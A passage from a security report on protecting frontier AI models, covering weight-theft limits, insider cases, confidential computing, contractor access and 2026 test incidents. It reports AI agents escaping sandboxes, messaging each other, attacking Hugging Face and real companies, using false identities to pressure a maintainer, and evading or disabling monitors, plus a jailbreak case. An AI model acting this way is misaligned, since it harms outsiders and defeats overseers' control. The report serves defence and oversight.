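A security team can also start from the time it needs to notice and stop a slow theft, and work out the limit from that. If it needs a week, it has to limit the transfer rate to about 26 megabits per second for the full file, or about 6.6 for the compressed one. The lower limit is safer because a thief inside the network may be able to compress the weights before sending them.

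Using several channels weakens the limit further. If twenty machines are each limited to 1 megabit per second, together they can send the full file in about nine days and the compressed file in a little over two. The developer therefore has to cap the total data leaving the protected network, including data sent by backup systems and administrators' tools.

The lowest workable cap depends on how much data the protected machines legitimately need to send. It can be quite low for a service that produces only text. A service producing a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would need 32 megabits per second for its answers. A thief who took over the whole connection could send 2 terabytes of weights in under six days, but customers would stop getting answers and the company would notice. Sending the weights hidden in 1 per cent of the traffic would take about 19 months, or nearly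 five months for the compressed file. A research cluster that routinely exchanges large datasets with the outside would need a much higher cap.

The cap does not stop a thief from carrying the file out of the building. Copying the full 2 terabytes to a portable drive that writes one gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes. Preventing this requires other measures, such as disabling ports, encrypting disks and checking equipment that leaves the site. Even the draft SL5 standard relies on hand-carried drives for large transfers.

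### Anthropic's hardening effort of April 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had concluded its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that its access controls and monitoring hadn't been built for, and it was adding infrastructure quickly.

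Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer.

Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that stays in force until someone removes it, so anyone who steals such an account can use that access immediately. The company also required its internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, retired old infrastructure configurations and shared services, and expanded its monitoring of individual machines.

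Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. This is stricter than a limit on transfer speed, which lets data go anywhere if it goes slowly. Data can leave only for approved destinations, so the protection depends on the list of exceptions. Such lists tend to grow, because every new tool that needs an outside connection adds an entry and few people have a reason to remove old ones. Anyone checking the control should ask for the list, with the owner and expiry date of each exception.

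The effort also shows that a list of controls is little guide to how widely a company applies them. Anthropic had listed two-party approval and outbound limits among its controls only two months earlier. In October 2024, it had planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights, but eighteen months later enough persistent access remained that reducing it was a priority.

In its description of the effort, Anthropic doesn't give the number of accounts that lost access or the exit criteria, so outsiders can see the work involved more clearly than the results. The company later acknowledged that it had overlooked its model evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

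### Employees who take information out

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took documents, not model weights. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google cloud account, according to trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

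While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The material in the case described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

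In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the theft counts, each of which carries up to ten years in prison, and the court scheduled sentencing for 1 September. By October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

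That month the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*): his own company, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with MiraclePlus. China Money Network notes that the sanctions bar Americans from investing in these entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions may deter future buyers of stolen secrets, but they came almost three years after Ding downloaded the files, too late to contain the theft.

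The trial evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to the ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but it went on for about eleven months. Most of the ten controls would have done little to stop it, because Ding was an employee with a valid login. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to about 6 megabytes, which takes 48 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second. Drawings take up more space, but still far less than a model. The uploads also may not have looked unusual, because they went to one of Google's own products.

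The measures for protecting ideas fit this case better. If each engineer can open only the documents their project needs, a thief can take less. Monitoring can also flag uploads of confidential files to personal accounts, whatever their size. Google had time to act on such a warning, since about eight months passed between the last upload and the download.

An insider can steal information without using the network. None of Anthropic's ten controls would stop an employee from hiding a recorder in a meeting room, though the sweeps for surveillance devices in its 2024 plans might find it.

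### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

A developer that runs its models on rented machines also has to consider the machine owner's employees. Anthropic offers Claude Opus 4.6 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. This arrangement led to a dispute on an AI safety forum in November 2025, when Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was probably breaking its own policy.

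The policy then in force listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that Anthropic's security should stop. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft ordered such a team to steal Claude's weights, it would have almost unlimited physical access to the company's machines running Claude. It could also alter access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice. A competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. Habryka cited a paper by Anthropic describing protections that would make this harder, and argued that most of them weren't yet standard in data centres.

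Habryka didn't consider the arrangement especially reckless, and thought the promise had been unrealistic from the start. He estimated that there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, including cloud services. He wrote that it had made no exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. Habryka later reported that Clinton had sent another short reply, saying that the May 2025 revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

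Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, relied on the same exclusion. He read "insider" to include people at other companies who had authorised access, citing a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft. His main concern about models at that level of capability was individuals or small groups of terrorists, and he didn't think a threat from cloud companies added much to that risk.

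Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the word that way. He estimated that the wider reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the company's promise, while readers of the policy would have expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. He later said that the attackers Anthropic should stop did include partner employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that the company was well protected against them, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security.

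After that clarification, the dispute shifted from the meaning of a word to whether someone with physical access but no permission could get the weights out. Another participant said that they couldn't at a competently run cloud company. Amazon's Nitro System, for example, is designed so that no Amazon employee, however senior, can access customer data, and the security firm NCC Group had reviewed it and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success.

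Habryka has the stronger argument about the wording. The policy listed "internal employees" separately from corporate espionage teams, and few readers would consider a Google executive an insider at Anthropic. Karnofsky's argument about the risk is reasonable as long as the main worry is a small terrorist group, but it weakens as models become more valuable to competitors, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models.

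Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. In its February 2026 appendix, Anthropic still didn't say whether a cloud company's staff could be insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* listed uneven security among the company's computing providers as one reason weight theft was becoming harder to prevent.

### Encrypting weights while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects model weights stored on a disk or sent across a network. But a chip needs the weights decrypted to compute with them, so on an ordinary server they are readable in memory while the model runs. Habryka's hypothetical espionage team would copy them from there.

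Encryption in use, also called confidential computing, is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts what it stores there with a key that stays inside the chip. An administrator who reads the memory from outside gets only scrambled data. The developer still has to ensure that the key to the weights goes only to a protected area running the right software, which hardware attestation is used to prove. The chip signs a statement of what hardware and software is running, using a built-in secret key, and the developer checks the signature before releasing the weights key.

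The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard published in September 2026 by the confidential computing company OPAQUE, applies this method to model weights. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its servers and sets the conditions for unlocking them. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the exchange that follows:

1. The program that will run the model asks a key broker, the service that controls the decryption key, for a challenge. This is a value that works only once, so nobody can reuse an old proof.
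2. The main processor produces a signed statement, and so does the AI chip if the developer requires it. The statement ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a transport key. The measurement is a short fingerprint of the software, which changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The broker checks the signatures and the certificates behind them, confirms that nobody has revoked them, and makes sure that the proof is fresh.
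4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker locks the decryption key so that only that program can open it. If anything differs, it sends no key.

OPAQUE designed the standard for developers whose customers want to run a valuable model on their own infrastructure. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, said it "protects the model from the customer". The same exchange could protect a model from a cloud company's staff. The developer can also withdraw access if the conditions change, but that can't bring back weights someone has already extracted.

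The public demonstration runs the broker and the model's program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence in place of statements from real chips and a placeholder in place of a real key. It therefore doesn't show that any of this works on real hardware. All 91 checks in the accompanying test suite pass, but they test the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips entirely.

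OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are better evidence, but a developer would still have to repeat the test on the machines it plans to use.

Physical attacks are a more serious problem, and researchers have documented them against confidential computing chips. If an attacker extracts the signing key from a chip, the broker can't distinguish the attacker's signature from a genuine one and may release the weights to an unprotected machine. Attestation would still make theft considerably harder, because a dishonest cloud employee would have to attack the chip itself instead of reading the memory. But it doesn't fully answer Habryka, who imagines thieves with physical access to the hardware and an executive's permission to take it apart.

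Attestation also can't show that the approved software is safe. An insider at the developer who gets a malicious program onto the approved list will receive the key even though the broker is working as intended. Changes to that list therefore need a second person's approval, just as access to the weights does.

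## Controlling contractors, outside testers and AI agents

Most people who help build or test a model never need its weights file. Contractors rate the model's answers, outside testers look for dangerous abilities, and AI agents run experiments and edit code on the company's machines. But all of them have to use the model, and many need a version with fewer safeguards than customers get. For example, a tester studying how well a model can attack a computer network learns little if a filter blocks every attempt.

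The company then removes a protection for a good reason and has to replace it, mostly with ordinary computer security. Under the rule of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its current task requires and loses it when the task ends. Giving every contractor, tester and agent a separate login or key makes this practical, because the company can see who did what and cancel one key without stopping everyone else. Logging has to be independent of the safeguards, so that it continues when a filter is turned off. Tests of dangerous abilities belong in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a program from all other systems.

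### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic uses classifiers, which automatically filter a model's inputs and outputs, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access to the models this way and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes the company's August 2026 Risk Report. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

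A flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use caused the gap by switching off both the blocking and the record of anything the filters would have caught. No reviewer received a warning, and the only way to look for misuse afterwards was to go back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic had left the vetting of contractors to outside vendors. Many of these vendors couldn't have stopped even "CB-1 threat actors", the least capable attackers the Risk Report considers in its analysis of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that, before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, such as a job in red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model's safeguards to find weaknesses).

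Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The company's own teams, who used the same systems, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes.

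That sample of 30 is weak evidence about the route the footnote describes. The red-teamers' job was to ask for dangerous material, so a malicious one's questions would look like everyone else's. If ten of the 378 transcripts were genuine attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have about a 57 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If there was one such transcript, the chance would be 8 per cent.

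Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to the reasoning reported in the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. But thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that a single conversation could help a great deal if somebody is stuck on one particular step. The figures also work out to an average of about 2,660 exchanges per contractor, so one person could have spread a long series of questions over many short conversations.

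The gap also shows how a company can overlook a route to its models. Anthropic hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report, and has since raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. It now believes there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A security team can look for such gaps by listing every route to a model and sending a harmless test request through each one, worded so that the filter should block it. If the request goes through, or the filter blocks it without logging it, the team has found a gap.

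### A contractor's key that opened too much

In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic about a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors from data-labelling firms had exploited a weakness in the platform to get an API key, a secret code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to run models unrelated to their assigned work.

The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of them, it also gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors didn't get any model weights or customer data, and they didn't break into the company's core networks.

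A narrower key would have limited the damage from the start, whereas the quick response limited it only after the tip arrived. The key for a project that rates one model's answers should work only for that model, from the vendor's systems, and until the project ends. thezvi thinks the stolen key was unlikely to have been used for weapons and worries more about distillation. The Risk Report counts roughly 10,000 transcripts or more as enough for a successful distillation attack. A simple script could easily collect 10,000 in two weeks, at about 700 a day.

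Anthropic could at least review the logs of what the contractors had done, because this time logs existed.

### Agents with an employee's permissions

An AI agent often works with the permissions of the employee who started it and can start further agents. The August Risk Report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither the company's logs nor its automated monitoring covered that employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started more agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs.

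Anthropic discovered the deletions because jobs were missing. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and deleted others by mistake, but it can't confirm this without a record. New controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. The monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of the sensitive clusters.

Where Anthropic monitors its agents, it often checks only a sample of what they do. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of its two monitors checks 25 per cent of the potentially harmful actions taken by the most common coding agents. It checks 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. At that lower rate, if the monitor picks requests independently, it has a 63 per cent chance of checking at least one of 500 requests made by an agent. But the request it checks may be harmless, and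 the check comes after the action.

A second stage then removes false alarms, so researchers have to read only about 50 cases a week. According to thezvi, it cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discards most of the real problems in two of the categories. The Risk Report also acknowledges that the monitoring can be disabled in simple ways. Anthropic left the details out of the public version because future models might learn them from their training data.

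Narrow credentials help even when monitoring misses something. OpenAI tested new monitoring by replaying situations in which one of its internal models had misbehaved. In one case that the monitoring missed, the model noticed that a machine had disappeared and began exploring others for no good reason. It got into machines belonging to the employee it was working for, but the barrier between employees blocked its attempts to get into colleagues' machines. OpenAI rated the incident low severity. A separate credential for the agent, valid only on the machines its task required, could have kept it off the employee's other machines as well.

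### The test incidents of 2026

Several organisations discovered in the summer of 2026 that models had acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each case, the testers had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their capabilities. The test environments were designed to give different levels of access.

| Test | What the environment should have allowed | What it allowed | Outsiders affected |
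| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's internal tests | Installing software packages through an internal service, with no direct internet access | Internet access and messages between separate agents, through flaws in shared systems | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services |
| Anthropic's tests, built by the company Irregular | No internet access | Full internet access, because of a misconfiguration | Three organisations in the cases disclosed in July, and others in a fourth case |
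| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Internet access, so that agents could download tools | The same access, with no instruction to leave real people alone | Maintainers of an open-source project and other users of the software platform GitHub |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that the agents were supposed to work separately, with network access only for installing packages. Instead, they found previously unknown flaws, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though not to its customer data.

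OpenAI could have caught this weeks earlier. During training in late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know about the messages or understand their significance. They rebuilt the affected service and allowed the tests to resume, and by 8 July the agents had regained access. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

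The choice of tasks made matters worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have no known solution. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier approaches the longer they worked.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. It looked at 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and within a day found three incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online.

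In the most damaging incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude attacked that company in four runs, obtaining credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed in about an hour. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the other at the end of July.

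The review missed a fourth incident because the AI agent it used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked some from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate independently. They included an attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The attack had gone unnoticed since January 2026.

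The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic (2026) later reported that the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is better evidence than the first review because it didn't depend on guessing correctly which tests could have had internet access.

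Before Anthropic published that result, US Representative Greg Casar had asked what period and which models the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company hadn't fully answered, and that nothing in its reply suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. That criticism is hard to dismiss, because Anthropic had logs of the runs but had mostly checked samples of them after the fact, and did a full search only when a competitor's disclosure prompted it.

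In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed the real targets were part of the exercise, but it later withdrew that claim as too strong. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Proper isolation would still have prevented all four incidents, but a company that leaves a connection open by mistake can't rely on the model not to use it.

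#### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI, a government body that tests frontier models, found 19 unauthorised actions by models in its tests, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, acting outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. No model escaped from a sandbox, and tests of this kind commonly allowed internet access.

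In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledged that in several cases only the alertness of people outside the institute had prevented a worse result.

The actions began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions had also made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means, but other agents broke the limits even when they had what they needed.

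### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. In August it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to four practices, and then let the tests resume. Anthropic says it follows the same practices. They don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards.

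The first practice is to run tests, by default, in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. The keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. The tester checks this setup before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its limits.

Next, to validate the setup before the real test, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. Humans supervise closely, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This trial runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester also confirms that each task has a solution, since agents that can't finish a task as intended tend to look for other ways to complete it.

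Explicit scope means the instructions list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants the instructions worded as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false. In Anthropic's own incidents, Claude treated real systems as part of a simulation after being falsely told that it had no internet access.

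A live monitor tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes beyond the scope of the exercise, the monitor alerts a person and ends it.

Each incident points to a different practice. Checking the connection beforehand would have been enough for the tests Irregular built, but not at OpenAI, where the connection was restricted as planned but the software behind it had unknown flaws. Having the model attack the sandbox first might have revealed those flaws. AISI had chosen to allow internet access, so it needed clear limits and live monitoring.

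On their own, written limits are the weakest of the four practices. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But the company also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The models' outputs always described the environment as simulated, so the rates in a real setting could be different.

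Monitoring has to cover more than the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three main incidents. The monitors that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably, but those that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. A record of network traffic doesn't have this weakness, since a connection from a sealed sandbox to the public internet is a violation regardless of the model's reasoning. The good result for live blocking also comes from incidents that Anthropic already knew about.

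### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

OpenAI's problem was mainly inside its own research network, so its changes affect training more. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It moved work to more secure environments, starting with safety research, and extended its monitoring to more of its models' tool use. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing.

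It also removed vulnerable shared services and reduced standing access, as Anthropic had begun to do in April. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a further change, under which breaking into one job or supporting service should no longer automatically give access to the wider network. This directly addresses the July incident, in which a service shared by many jobs gave the agents a way to communicate and a way out.

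These measures didn't prevent another failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

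The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, which leaves out the slowest part of the response. The August target for alerts is 30 minutes, about 50 times as long. In the July incident, more than seven weeks passed between the first sighting of internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. Stopping the model's output also doesn't stop a program that an agent has already started on someone else's server.

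Removing live internet access from training is the more important change, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time. But without that access, a model can't practise tasks that need the live web unless the company builds copies of the sites. The change also doesn't stop a model from moving between the company's internal systems, as the agents did in July. The review before staff use addresses a different risk, which is that employees give a model credentials and real work it didn't have in a research environment.

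### A checklist for granting access

The same checks work for contractors, outside testers and AI agents, though the last four matter mostly for tests and agents. Whoever grants access should also decide who will look for the signs of failure, and how often.

| Before granting access | Sign that it has failed |
| --- | --- |
| Write down the task, the model version it needs and the end date | A key still works after the task has ended, or opens a model the task doesn't need |
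| Give each person and each agent separate credentials | Nobody can tell from the logs who made a request, or cancelling one key stops other people's work |
| Match the vetting to what the person can reach, and check the vendor's vetting | The company can't say who screened a user, or for what |
| Keep logs in a system that neither the user nor the safeguard settings can switch off | A test request that should trigger a filter leaves no record |
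| Test the sandbox before every run, including the services it shares with other jobs | Any connection appears that isn't on the approved list, even a harmless one |
| Confirm that the task has a permitted solution, and state the limits as instructions | Agents keep working on tasks that no model has ever solved, or act on targets outside the list |
| Monitor actions and network traffic live, with the power to stop the run | The first warning comes from a tip, an affected company or missing data |
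| Name one person who receives every warning and can halt the work | Staff had already seen the problem, and the work went on |

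## Deciding which customers may use the most capable models

A developer can keep a list of every contractor and tester who uses its models, but it knows far less about its customers, who may number in the hundreds of millions. Before releasing a very capable model, it has to decide how many of these customers may use it, and how much of the release it wants to be able to reverse if it has misjudged the danger.

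| Choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back | What it can't take back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use only | Staff and their AI agents | All access | Weights that someone has already stolen |
| Vetted access with fewer safeguards | Customers who pass checks on identity and purpose | One customer's access, or everyone's | Software flaws and attack code that customers have already obtained |
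| General release with safeguards | Almost anyone with an account | The same, and it can tighten the filters for all users at once | Answers that people have saved, including those used to train a rival model |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Only the copy it hosts itself | Every downloaded copy |

A developer can widen access at any time by moving down the table, but it can't reverse a move to the last row. Anthropic, for example, moved one family of models from vetted access to general release in nine weeks.

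### From Project Glasswing to Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to sell openly. The company instead gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the named partners. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access so they could scan their own systems and open-source code.

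These roughly 50 partners soon found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose them mainly by how much harm an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements, which the company didn't specify in the announcement. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were reportedly among those admitted, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

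Anthropic also wrote on 2 June that a general release would need much stronger safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the release followed the statement. The two are hard to reconcile unless the safeguards became sufficient during that week.

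Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on the same day, are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. In Fable 5, classifiers block requests on sensitive topics in cybersecurity and biology, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a user who gets slightly past them gets answers only to requests of that kind.

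Anthropic said that under 5 per cent of sessions fell back to the weaker model, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. That is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security. The rate is presumably much higher for professional security testers, the intended users of a vetted version.

### The suspension in June

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It explained later that month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

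The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99 per cent figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

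Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce. At first, Mythos 5 returned only to US organisations that the government had approved.

The suspension is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours. It also shows that someone else can force the developer to do so, on evidence the developer disputes. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the draft, severity depends on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability.

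A similar order would cause similar trouble today. Anthropic now checks vetted customers' identity documents, but it accepts driving licences, which usually don't show nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality.

### Who can get Mythos now

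Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November and again share one underlying model. Biomedical researchers apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program and security teams through a Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Approval under one programme doesn't loosen the other's safeguards. The cybersecurity programme has had three tiers since October, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

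| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised break-in tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

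All three tiers include Mythos 5.2. In April only about 50 organisations had a Mythos model. By November an independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription could apply to use one with some of its cybersecurity safeguards relaxed. The researcher might get an answer in two days. Anthropic doesn't say on its page how many applicants it has admitted.

A small firm that breaks into clients' systems with their permission, a service called penetration testing, would go through these steps to get Red Team Access:

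1. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number. The person applying shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.
2. To show that it does the work it describes, a firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year.
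3. The firm attests that it has certain security controls, including logins that resist phishing, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound traffic and background checks on staff.
4. After approval, an administrator gives access only to members of the team named in the application. If the firm exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces in Anthropic's developer console lose access until it is back within the limit.
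5. The approval covers work on the firm's own systems. To serve clients it needs a second approval, normally for a service in which its staff run the model and clients see only finished work.
6. Anthropic keeps the firm's data for a time by default so that it can look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

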